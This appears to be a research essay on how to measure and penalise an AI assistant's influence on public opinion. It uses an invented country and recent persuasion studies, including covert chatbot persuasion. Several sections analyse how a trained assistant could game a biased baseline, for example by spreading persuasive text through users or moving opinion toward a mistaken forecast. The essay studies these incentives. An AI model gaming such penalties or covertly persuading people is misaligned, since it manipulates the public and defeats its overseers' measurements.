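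In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) complain that Westwood has withheld his code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. They usefully distinguish people who use a chatbot to help with their answers, typically on open-ended questions, from software that completes a survey alone. To do damage at scale, such software would also have to keep up a believable account on a survey platform for a long time, which they say nobody has demonstrated.

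In the invented country, if 1% of the respondents are AI agents that all support the policy, the poll shows 53.5% support instead of 53%, and the assistant's estimated effect, measured from the true baseline, rises from 6 points to 6.5. If 16% are agents, the poll shows 60.5% when they all support the policy. When they all oppose it, the poll shows 44.5%, and the assistant would appear to have lowered support. If the same 16% answered at random, they would pull the result towards 50%, to 52.5%.

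Interviewing more people the same way doesn't help, because the share of false answers stays the same. Pollsters could go back to interviewing people face to face, but some people answer differently when an interviewer is present. A poll that switched methods in 2026 would not be comparable with the online polls behind the forecast unless the pollsters ran both versions at the same time and measured the difference.

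## The previous release of the assistant as the reference

Holdouts, regional trials, synthetic controls and forecasts all try to estimate what opinion would be without the assistant. A developer can more easily estimate what opinion would be if people were still using the previous version, which is called the previous-release baseline.

Suppose the developer in the invented country has released four versions, one a year, and each adds 1.5 points to support. Of those 1.5 points, 0.5 come from people's own use and 1 from other people's. Together, the four releases produce the assistant's total effect of 6 points. If the developer had stopped at the third version, support in 2026 would be 51.5% instead of 53%, so the previous-release baseline is 51.5%.

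### Serving two versions at random

At each launch, the developer has two working versions and can randomly assign willing users to either one. Nobody has to go without an assistant, so refusal, dropout and secret use should be much rarer than in a holdout. If the versions look alike, users need not know which one they have, which avoids the resentment a regional blackout might cause.

Technology companies routinely run tests like this. Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop where the standard problem was to predict, from a week of data, how a change to a ranking algorithm would affect use six months later. They note that chatbot companies may have a similar problem when they change the model or its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. To measure opinion, a developer would mainly have to add a survey.

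To detect the half-point difference in people's own use, the developer needs about 157,000 respondents on each version, or about 80,000 if it also polls them before the launch and their answers in the two polls correlate at 0.7. The test also has to run for a long time. If the half point builds up evenly over a year, the difference after four weeks would be about 0.04 points, and detecting it would take about 26 million respondents on each version.

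Randomizing versions by region would capture some of the spillover, and it is much easier to defend than a blackout because every region keeps an assistant. If 80% of people's contacts are inside their own region, the difference between regions with different versions would be 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.3 points. But even with good pre-launch polls, detecting that difference would take about 185 regions with 1,000 respondents each, and the invented country has only 40 regions.

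### The effect of one system rather than another

Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, give a precise name to what a test of two versions estimates. They call the rule that produces a chatbot's messages from the conversation so far a conversational policy, a term that covers the model's training, its instructions and settings such as temperature. The policy effect is the average difference in an outcome, Y, between two such rules:

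policy effect = average of [Y(new system) − Y(old system)]

This is the effect of deploying one conversational system rather than another. The total effect instead compares the assistant with no system at all. Fresh and Shin also assume that one respondent's outcome does not depend on which system other respondents get, so their policy effect leaves out spillover. For the fourth release in the invented country, a lottery among users who mix freely gives 0.5 points, while the release's full effect is 1.5 points and the assistant's total effect is 6.

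The lottery assigns people to a system, but the users also shape the conversations that follow. In Fresh and Shin's example, a researcher assigns a therapist and an internet troll to the same uncivil chatbot. The therapist soon gets calmer replies from it, while the troll provokes worse ones. As in a holdout, the analyst therefore has to compare people by the system they were assigned, including those who never mentioned politics.

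Suppose 10% of users discuss the policy with the old version, and 60% of them support it. The new version is chattier, so another 10% of users discuss the policy with it, and 45% of these support it. Among people who discussed the policy, support would be 60% on the old version and 52.5% on the new one, even if nobody had changed their mind.

### Covert and open persuasion

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment of this type in ordinary use. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first got a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second got the same kind of chatbot, unmodified. The third also got the unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

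Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or about 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

That is good evidence about covert lobbying, but everyone in the experiment had a chatbot, so the comparison shows only the effect of adding a hidden aim to one. If the unmodified chatbot had moved everybody's opinion by 2 points, the result would have been the same. The covert chatbot also argued against whatever each person believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, whereas a lean built into a commercial assistant could push everyone the same way.

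The estimate is also imprecise. If the three groups were equal in size and adjusting for earlier answers removed half the variance, 0.034 would be only about one standard error from zero. An experiment of this size would have almost no chance of detecting the direct effect of a release in the invented country, which is half a point, or 0.01 standard deviations on an evenly split question.

Assigned conversations produce far larger effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had British participants rate a policy position, discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rate it again. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters, and in a later study 5.9 points further than professional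 canvassers.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

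The paper closest to a comparison of releases is *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026). Its first study, in August 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. By November three of the four companies had newer models, so a second study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5, along with Grok 4 again. But both studies compared each model with a placebo, such as an unrelated video, and not with its predecessor. In the first study the chatbot argued a fixed side of each issue, and in the second it argued against whatever the participant believed, so a difference between the two sets of results could come from the models or from the task.

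| Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|
| Covertly persuasive chatbot for eight weeks, against an unmodified one (Kalla) | 1 point |
| One openly persuasive conversation, against an unmodified chatbot (Kalla) | 21 points |
| Persuasive AI, against a non-political chat (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 12.9 points |
| The same, five to ten months later | 1.9 points |
| Persuasive AI on immigration, against a placebo, August 2025 (Chen and colleagues) | 20.3 points |

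The British figures are shifts on a 100-point scale and the others are shifts in the share of supporters, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Assigned conversations show how far a model can shift the opinion of someone who spends a quarter of an hour on an argument, but not how often people have such conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues say that these conditions are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness. Kalla's covert condition lets people choose what to talk about, so it accounts for exposure, but only over eight weeks and on one policy. None of these experiments compares people who have had an assistant for years with people who have not.

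Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that strong results in studies have not carried over into the real world. He reasons that if campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to superhuman persuaders, we should be able to see the results, and he finds no evidence of any. This is a fair point about deliberate campaigns, which reach only some voters. It applies less to a lean shared by everyone's assistant, which would leave no unaffected voters for comparison.

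Comparing versions works best when a new one is suddenly and markedly different. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model instructed to argue for or against it. Several leading models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for it. A single instruction can therefore greatly change an assistant's effect on people's beliefs. If a release lost such a safeguard and its direct effect jumped by 5 points, a test with about 1,600 respondents on each version would probably detect the change.

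### Four small steps

A slow drift is much harder to catch. Suppose a regulator in the invented country allows each release to move opinion by up to 2 points from the previous-release baseline. For the first release, the baseline is no assistant.

| Release | Full effect of this release | Result under the 2-point rule | Total effect so far | Difference in a user-level test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
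| First | 1.5 points | Allowed | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Second | 1.5 | Allowed | 3 | 0.5 |
| Third | 1.5 | Allowed | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | Allowed | 6 | 0.5 |

The developer complies every time, and the assistant still moves the public by 6 points. Lowering the limit to 1 point would stop all four releases if the regulator could measure their full effects, but none if it relied on tests among users, which measure an effect of only half a point per release.

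How much change the rule allows each year also depends on how often the developer releases a new version. It allows 2 points with one release a year and 8 with one release a quarter. A yearly limit would remove the incentive to split a change across several releases, but opinion could still move by the full limit in the same direction every year.

The rule can even block a correction. A fifth release that dropped the assistant's slanted summaries but kept correcting the hospital rumour would eventually lower support from 53% to 48%. The rule would prohibit this 5-point move from the previous-release baseline, so the developer would have to remove the slant over three releases. The stepwise inaction baseline at least doesn't stop an assistant from correcting earlier harm.

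### Keeping one old version as a fixed reference

An obvious remedy is for the developer to freeze one version as the reference, keep it running, and compare every later version with it. If the first version is the reference, the second is 1.5 points away and the third is 3, so the 2-point rule would stop the third. If the regulator used only tests among users, it would notice later, because the direct differences grow by half a point per release and the sixth version would be the first to exceed the limit.

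The choice of version to freeze is arbitrary, and it changes the answer. These are the distances of the fourth release from each possible reference:

| Frozen version | Full effect | User-level test |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Second | 3 | 1 |
| Third | 1.5 | 0.5 |

None of the frozen versions gives 6, because each has its own lean, which the comparison treats as neutral. Freezing the earliest version comes closest here, but only because all four releases shift support in the same direction. If the first version had lowered support by 2 points before later ones raised it, using it as the reference would overstate the assistant's effect by 2 points.

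An old model also becomes a less useful reference as its knowledge ages. Suppose the government rewrites the policy in 2025 to exempt small firms. The current assistant explains the new policy, while the frozen one still describes the old version. Any difference between their users' opinions would then partly reflect the frozen assistant's outdated information, not the newer assistant's slant.

If the developer let the frozen model search the web, it would find articles that newer assistants helped to write, and its answers would change with them. Fresh and Shin make a stable system a formal condition for estimating a policy effect, and they list updates, memory of earlier conversations and shared retrieval (looking things up in a common source) among the things that can violate it. Security fixes also change the system, and a developer can hardly leave a known flaw open for years for the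 sake of an experiment.

Users change as well. The first version didn't seem slow or ignorant to users in 2022, who had nothing better to compare it with, but it will to someone who gets it in 2026 after using the fourth version. That person might use it half as much, which would halve its direct effect from 0.5 to 0.25 points and widen the measured gap from 1.5 to 1.75 points. Or they might take half of their questions to a rival that leans as strongly as the fourth version. Their own use of the two assistants would then add 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 points, and the gap would shrink to 0.75 points.

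As the reference gets older, the previous-release baseline therefore loses its main advantage, which is that people are willing to use either version. Keeping an old model running also costs money, since it needs its own computers and staff while its users generate little revenue. A company could save most of this money by paying people for short sessions with the old model, but it would then measure assigned conversations instead of ones people chose to have.

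A placebo like the one Chen and colleagues used would be a better fixed reference for such sessions. An unrelated video doesn't go out of date, doesn't favor a side on the policy and costs almost nothing to keep. If the developer repeated exactly the same task with every release, the results could be compared across releases, although each would still cover only the immediate effect of one conversation.

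### Adding up the estimates

A developer that has tested every release might hope to recover the total effect by adding the results together. In principle this works. Let S₄ be support in 2026 as it is, S₃ what it would be if the releases had stopped at the third version, and so on down to S₀, where nobody ever had the assistant. Then:

(S₄ − S₃) + (S₃ − S₂) + (S₂ − S₁) + (S₁ − S₀) = S₄ − S₀

The middle terms cancel, leaving 53 − 47 = 6. But every term has to refer to 2026, and the developer tested the second release years earlier. That release's effect may have faded, as the AI's effect did in the British study, or grown as its arguments spread. The first release had no predecessor, so a developer that compares only versions cannot estimate the last term. Even if its tests were perfect, the effects it measured would sum to 4.5 instead of 6.

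Selection distorts the sum further. Companies launch the features that do well in tests, and some do well by luck, so the launched features' estimates are too high on average, a bias called the winner's curse. Kessler's *Overcoming the Winner's Curse* corrected for it in tests that Amazon ran in 2023 and found that the combined effect of the launched features was nearly 60% smaller than the plain sum. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) checked a similar correction against 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on fresh samples. The correction reduced the average error by about a fifth.

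For opinion, the bias would probably be in the opposite direction, because a developer under a penalty wants to find a small effect. Suppose the developer compares 20,000 users of each new version with 20,000 users of the previous one, which gives a standard error of half a point, and launches only if the estimated rise is below half a point. If the true direct effect is half a point, half of the tests will fail. After each failure, the developer makes a trivial change and tests again. The estimates that pass will average 0.1 points, so the estimates for four releases will add up to 0.4 points, while their true direct effects add up to 2 points.

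The usual corrections need care here. Mudd and colleagues pull each estimate towards zero, which would make these estimates even worse. Kessler's method pulls them towards the average of all the tests, including the failures, which would raise them. A simpler solution is to measure the effect again on different people after the decision to launch. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) applies the same principle by using separate data to pick a winner and to evaluate it.

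If the developer tests the parts of a release separately, the tests will also miss any interactions between them. Suppose a warmer tone alone raises support by 0.2 points and longer answers alone also raise it by 0.2, but the two together raise it by 0.5 because people trust longer answers more when the tone is warm. Adding the results of the separate tests gives only 0.4.

Researchers disagree about how often overlapping tests interact in practice. *Synthesizing Evidence* (2025) cites evidence from online platforms that interactions are rare, while *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (2026) warns that they can be common. In *Multi-Experiment Analysis*, a paper from LinkedIn, Hosseini (2026) points out that overlapping tests can produce estimates that match no combination of features a company could launch. He proposes estimating the effects jointly, which would also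 give the effect of any chosen combination. A developer can avoid this problem by testing each release as a whole.

Spillover causes the largest error in the invented country, and none of these corrections addresses it. If the first release is tested against no assistant and each later release is tested as a whole against its predecessor, with no selection or fading, the four user-level estimates of 0.5 add up to 2 points, which is the assistant's direct effect. If the developer knew that spillover was twice as large as the direct effect, it could multiply by three and get 6. But it could learn that ratio only from an experiment that varies how many of a person's contacts use the assistant, and the ratio might change from one release to the next.

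## Using an estimated baseline inside a penalty

A developer could use the estimate from any of these methods in place of B in the penalty formula. A researcher who only wants to know how far the assistant moved opinion can publish a biased estimate with a warning about the direction of the bias. But the warning has no effect on training, which favours whatever raises the reward, including any kind of influence that the estimate misses.

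### Influence that the estimate misses

Suppose the developer in the invented country uses support among held-out people as the baseline. Support among users is 2 points higher, so the assistant's reward is 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 9, whereas the true baseline would give 7. The penalty leaves out the 4 points of influence that spread through other people. The table compares four possible assistants, each with a task reward of 10.

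| Assistant | Effect of own use | Effect of others' use | Reward with the true baseline | Reward with the holdout baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no influence | 0 points | 0 points | 10 | 10 |
| Persuades only its own users | 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| The assistant in the example | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Writes persuasive text for users to pass on | 0.5 | 7 | 6.25 | 9.75 |

The last assistant hardly argues with its users, but it helps them write posts, letters and articles that spread its lean to everyone else. It shifts opinion by 7.5 points, more than any of the others, yet with the holdout baseline it gets a higher reward than an assistant that shifts opinion by only 2 points.

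Influence that reaches the holdout can also shrink the measured gap. In the earlier variation where users have already heard the arguments their friends repeat, spillover raises support more among held-out people than among users, so the penalty covers only 1 of the 5 points. An assistant that persuaded its own users by 2 points and had no further effect would receive twice the penalty.

A baseline built from donor countries has the same weakness on a larger scale. The synthetic control gives country A a weight of 0.6, so if people in A also use the assistant, each point it adds to support there raises the baseline by 0.6 points and cuts the penalty by 0.3. If the assistant raised support in A by 10 points, the synthetic control would reach 53% and the penalty would disappear. The developer also gains by launching everywhere at once, because the penalty is 2.1 when 30% of people in the donor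 countries use the assistant, 0.6 when 80% do and zero when everybody does.

The assistant can't move a pre-adoption forecast, which the analyst could compute from old data before the launch. But if the forecast is wrong, the assistant earns the most by moving opinion to match it. The straight-line forecast of 46% is a point too low. An assistant with no influence leaves support at 47% and earns 9.5, while one that shows interference behaviour by lowering support a point earns the full 10. If the forecast were 48%, an assistant would earn the full reward by raising support a point. In both cases the rewarded distortion is as large as the forecast error. A forecast is therefore a safer baseline than a holdout while the error is small, but the error grows every year.

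These are deductions from the penalty formula. Nobody seems to have trained a conversational assistant against an estimate of public opinion, so it is unclear how readily a model would learn to exploit these gaps in real training. The closest test is the simulated recommender of Carroll and colleagues. Their neural network's estimates were accurate for the penalised system but far too favourable to the manipulative one. The penalty still worked, but the simulated users did not influence one another, so the experiment could not show what happens when the baseline does not account for spillover.

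### Late surveys and chance

The developer receives a user's rating of an answer almost immediately, but the effect of answers on public opinion builds up over months, and pollsters then need time to measure it. If the assistant shifts opinion by an eighth of a point a month and the first survey arrives after six months, opinion has already moved three quarters of a point, and the developer may have replaced the version responsible. A single national figure also can't show which of many millions of answers caused the change. A developer could use that figure to decide whether to keep a release, and a regulator could use it to set a fine, but it provides very little information for training.

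The figure will also be noisy. Suppose that a method estimates the total effect without bias and with a standard error of 2 points, slightly better than the 2.3 points in the 40-region trial before any adjustment for earlier polls. For an assistant with no effect, the estimates would scatter around zero. The penalty takes the absolute difference, so an error in either direction costs something, and on average the assistant pays for:

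2 × √(2/π) ≈ 1.6 points

A real shift of 1 point raises this average only to 1.8, so the first point of influence adds only a fifth of the intended penalty. Noise also makes versions hard to compare. If one version has no effect and another adds 1.5 points, as each release does in the invented country, the second would get the smaller penalty about 42% of the time.

There are two common remedies. With a tolerance band, the developer is penalized for the full estimate if it falls outside the band, say 4 points either way, and not at all if it falls inside. With a penalty on a confidence bound, only the distance between zero and the nearer end of the 95% interval is penalized, and there is no penalty if the interval includes zero. The table gives the average number of points penalized.

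| True effect | Plain penalty | Band of 4 points | Confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 2.2 |

Both remedies nearly eliminate the penalty caused by chance. The band leaves most small shifts unpenalized, including those from a series of releases that each add 1.5 points. The confidence bound leaves much more unpenalized, and it rewards imprecise measurement. If the developer conducted a quarter of the interviews, the standard error would double to 4 points, and the average penalty for a 6-point effect would fall from 2.2 points to 0.8. Anyone who uses a confidence bound should therefore fix the sample size in advance or have someone other than the developer do the polling.

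Another option is to charge the developer the square of the estimate minus the square of its standard error. The average charge is then zero when the true effect is zero and 36 when it is 6. Individual charges would still vary widely, and some would be negative, so the developer would receive a bonus for a lucky poll.

Raising λ to make up for what a band lets through is risky too. Lindner and colleagues describe designers who start with a high λ and lower it in steps until the agent does its job. The useful range may be so narrow that a single step takes the agent from doing nothing to being unsafe.

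They also discuss a kind of randomness that bigger polls can't reduce. Where small disturbances have large consequences, almost any action leads to a world unlike the baseline, so a capable agent under a heavy penalty would learn to do nothing. Public opinion may be like this, since an assistant's answers could affect which story spreads in the week before a close election. Following a suggestion by Armstrong and Levinstein, they propose comparing how likely each outcome is with and without the agent, averaged over outside disturbances, instead of comparing single histories. As of 2021, they knew of nobody who had implemented this. For opinion, both sides of the comparison would have to be averages over many possible versions of 2026, and the observed 53% comes from only one.

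### Bracketing the truth with several estimates

An analyst can sometimes use several biased estimates to bound the true effect. In the invented country, the holdout gives an estimate of 2 points and the regional trial gives 5.2. If other people's use moves opinion in the same direction as a person's own use, both estimates are too low, so the true effect is at least 5.2 points.

Comparing the regional and holdout estimates partly tests that assumption. The regional trial captures more of the spillover than the holdout does, so a larger regional estimate suggests that spillover is positive. In the backlash case, the true effect was 1 point, the regional estimate was 1.2 and the holdout estimate was 2. A regional estimate below the holdout estimate is a sign that both are too high.

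The check fails when national and local spillover have opposite signs. Suppose friends and local sources raise support by 3.2 points, but national newspapers react to the assistant's slant with critical coverage that lowers support by 4 points everywhere. The holdout still gives 2 points and the regional trial 5.2, because the newspapers reach all regions alike. The total effect is 2 + 3.2 − 4 = 1.2 points. *Identification of treatment response with social interactions* (Manski, 2010) found more generally that random assignment usually can't identify effects when some people are "leaders" who may affect everyone else. Newspaper editors and party politicians who use an assistant fit that description.

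There is no equally dependable upper bound. The forecast gives 7 points, which is too high only because unrelated events raised support. If those events had instead pushed support 2 points below the trend, support in 2026 would be 50%, and the forecast would give an effect of 4 points when the true effect is 6. The supposed upper bound would then be below the regional trial's lower bound of 5.2, so the analyst would at least know that an assumption had failed.

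Forecasts are still worth including in the comparison because they don't depend on knowing who influences whom. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* tested this in simulations on a map of American counties, 200 of which received an invented policy that also affected their neighbours. When the researchers misjudged which counties were exposed, the control group included counties the policy had affected. The forecast-based estimate of the policy's effect on the whole population did not depend on that judgement. But the simulations forecast only one period ahead, and opinion in the invented country has had four years to drift.

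Econometricians call a quantity partially identified when the data are compatible with more than one value of it, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains. Manski's approach is to begin with what the data show without further assumptions, and then to add assumptions one at a time. The first step is usually discouraging. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) restates his 1990 result that, for an outcome between 0 and 1, the range of possible average effects has a width of 1 and always includes zero. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the range. For the invented country, leaving sampling error aside, such a report would look like this:

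| Assumptions, each added to those above | Possible total effect |
|---|---|
| Support without the assistant was between 0% and 100% | −47 to 53 points |
| The assistant lowers nobody's support | 0 to 53 |
| The regional trial is a lower bound | 5.2 to 53 |
| Since 2022, other events have moved support by at most 2 points from its trend | 5.2 to 9 |

The upper end depends almost entirely on the last assumption, a judgement about how much else could have happened in four years. No experiment in the invented country can test it.

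Methods that compare places have a similar gap. In *Learning about Treatment Effects in Panels under Unknown Interference*, Wei (2026) shows that when the comparison places may also be affected, the data determine the effect only relative to the spillover. The estimate of 4.2 points from donor countries where 30% of people use assistants fits a total effect of 6 points if support in the donors rose by 1.8, and fits a total effect of 10 equally well if it rose by 5.8. More donors can't resolve this, because adding the same amount to the effect and to every spillover leaves all the comparisons unchanged.

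Only an outside limit on the spillover can narrow the range. Wei applies the method to a law that made Arizona employers verify that their workers could legally work, which may have driven migrants to other states. An earlier study estimated that the law reduced the affected group's share of the state's population by 1.5 percentage points. Wei capped the combined response of the other states at one, two or four times the size of that group in Arizona. Under every cap, the 95% range included both positive and negative effects. Even such a cap would be hard to justify for opinion, because one argument can persuade any number of people, while only a limited number of migrants can leave Arizona.

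Lafférs and Mellace (2020), in *Identification of the average treatment effect when SUTVA is violated*, derive bounds that depend on the share of people for whom the no-spillover assumption may fail. Where everyone lives among AI users, that share is the whole population, and the data can rule out very little. *Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings* (2026) attributes wide bounds to a lack of information rather than a failure of estimation.

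A regulator could still base the penalty on the bottom of the range. If the assumptions hold, this would never penalize the developer for more change than the assistant caused. In the invented country, it would cover 5.2 of the 6 points, compared with 2 for the holdout. The developer would still have an incentive to influence opinion through national media, because the regional trial can't detect that effect.

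### Removing the incentive to influence people

Because there are so many ways to get the baseline wrong, a developer might prefer not to use one. The reward itself often creates the incentive for manipulation. If supporters of the policy tend to give the assistant better ratings, and training maximises ratings, then converting users to the policy increases the reward. A developer would not need a poll to remove that incentive.

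*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to cause harm by deliberately manipulating it, and suggests political beliefs as a possible example. Its method counts an action's effect on the reward along every causal path except those through the delicate part. It does this by calculating the reward as if that part had developed as it would have under some default action. If users' views were the delicate part, an assistant would get the rating each user would have given had their views taken their default course, so it would gain nothing by changing those views.

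In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. The modified agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. It has no incentive to control where the person stands, so it has no reason to put them back, and interference behaviour and offsetting don't arise.

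The method still needs an estimate of the default course. The paper describes three ways to get one: simulating a trusted default policy, applying a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or freezing that part at its present state. These resemble the population baselines discussed above, but errors in them do less damage. If the developer froze opinion at its 2022 level of 44%, the assistant would cater to some views that people no longer held. But it would not be rewarded for bringing those views back, whereas a penalty on distance from 44% would reward that. In the paper's simulation of a content recommender, all three versions reduced the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

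Preferences in that simulation still drifted. The simulated users grew more interested in whatever they were shown, so accurate recommendations changed their tastes even though the system had no incentive to change them. Completely random recommendations also caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with no incentive to influence the delicate part may still influence it systematically as a side effect. Their method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They say stability is easy to disprove with an example but hard to prove.

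They suggest that political preferences might be stable because they already withstand pressure from many competing sides. This is plausible for one recommender or newspaper among many, but less so for an assistant that everybody uses, because no other source of comparable reach competes with it. In the invented country, 5 of the 6 points come from a slant in the assistant's summaries. If that slant came from the model's training text rather than from an incentive, removing incentives would not remove it.

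Carroll and colleagues make the same objection to systems designed not to plan around their users' future preferences. In their simulation, a recommender that looked only one step ahead shifted users' preferences away from their natural course, though less than one that planned further ahead. The one-step recommender scored 40% below the penalised system on their combined measure of engagement under present, initial and natural preferences.

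Experiments also cannot measure these path-specific effects beyond a single step, and calculating them requires a simulation or strong assumptions. A developer who can't simulate how a nation's beliefs would evolve by default would have to use one of the cruder versions.

### Testing answers for balance

A developer could also test the assistant's answers instead of penalizing shifts in public opinion. Such a test gives results before launch, shows which answer is at fault, and doesn't require a population unaffected by AI assistants. It also avoids making a company responsible for keeping public opinion near a target, which many people would find more alarming than a slanted chatbot.

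Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, offer a version based on human judgement. They define a neutral answer on a divisive issue as one that wins as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping approval equal between them. They tested this on 20 American issues with 7,434 participants, who rated answers without knowing which model had written them. GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama leaned liberal by default, but Grok did not. Answers with one short paragraph for each side did best. On average, approval of these answers differed by less than 5% between the sides and was less than 10% below what people gave answers that took their own side.

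This suggests that users would accept balanced assistants, and it gives developers a public test, whereas the companies' neutrality tests are proprietary. But the study only had participants rate the answers and did not measure whether reading them changed anyone's views. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that conversations with a model can change political attitudes "even when no persuasion is intended".

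An answer that gives both sides equal space can still change overall support for a policy. Suppose 47% of people in the invented country support the policy, and then everyone reads an answer that both sides consider perfectly fair. If the case for the policy persuades 15% of opponents and the case against it persuades 5% of supporters, support gains about 8 points and loses about 2.4, ending at about 52.6%. This 5.6-point shift may well be a good thing, since people heard the other side's arguments and some found them convincing, but a test for balance would not detect it.

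Hearing the other side can have a sizeable effect on opinion. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people argued about politics with an AI partner. They moved further toward the opposing view than people who wrote an essay without AI, and the difference in opinion polarisation was 0.43 standard deviations. The researchers attribute part of this to the AI's arguments. Because the AI argued one side, the result doesn't show how much a two-sided summary would change minds.

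A reputation for neutrality may even make an assistant more persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a chatbot tried to correct people's misconceptions. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less (interval 16% to 40%), among people who had read a strong warning that the model was biased against their party. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), participants often treated a chatbot with a hidden value framing as a neutral aide, and it shifted their views on defence spending. If an assistant had passed a public test for balance, people would trust it on every subject, including those the test had not covered.

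Opinion polls can miss an assistant's effects on behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes correlate with its effects on behaviour. If an assistant got supporters of the policy to vote more often without changing anyone's mind, P would stay at its baseline and the penalty would be zero. The experiments took place in paid surveys, where people may be more attentive than at home.

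It seems sensible to train on balance tests, which are fast and specific enough for that purpose, and to audit with population estimates. Population estimates are slow, but they can reveal effects that tests of single answers were not designed to find. This arrangement keeps public opinion out of the reward. The audit would still need a baseline, with all the biases described above, but training would not directly reward the assistant for exploiting them.

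### Who could run the measurement

A developer that audited itself could choose among the holdout, the regional trial and the forecast, since all three are defensible in a technical report. It would tend to favor the holdout, which gives the smallest effect.

A company also has data only on its own users. When a user leaves, the company can't tell whether they have stopped using assistants or switched to a rival, and it doesn't know what their friends use. It could pay for a national poll, but it couldn't link the answers to the use of other companies' products. An independent body, such as a statistics office or a group of university researchers, could run the same poll every year, but to relate the results to AI use it would need data from every large company on how use varied by place and date.

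Part of this data may soon be available in the European Union. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT was now a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The law applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to come under them (Stanciuc 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses, including risks to elections.

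*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two ways the designation gives researchers access to data. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request data to study such risks and whether the company's countermeasures are adequate. Article 40(12) gives other researchers, including those at nonprofits, access to whatever is public on the service's interface, which will probably yield little for a chatbot because most conversations are private. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40(4) to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

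It is unsettled how much of ChatGPT the rules cover. The designation is based on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, so it may not cover conversations in which the model doesn't search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. This matters for an opinion audit because ChatGPT may explain a policy to a user without searching the web.

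Even full access would give researchers only the data a company already holds. Usage figures by region and week would improve the synthetic controls and the natural experiments, and records of which users got which version would help compare releases. But a right to request data does not include a right to withhold an assistant from a random group of people or regions. To do that, researchers would need the company's cooperation or a government order before most people had started using the product.
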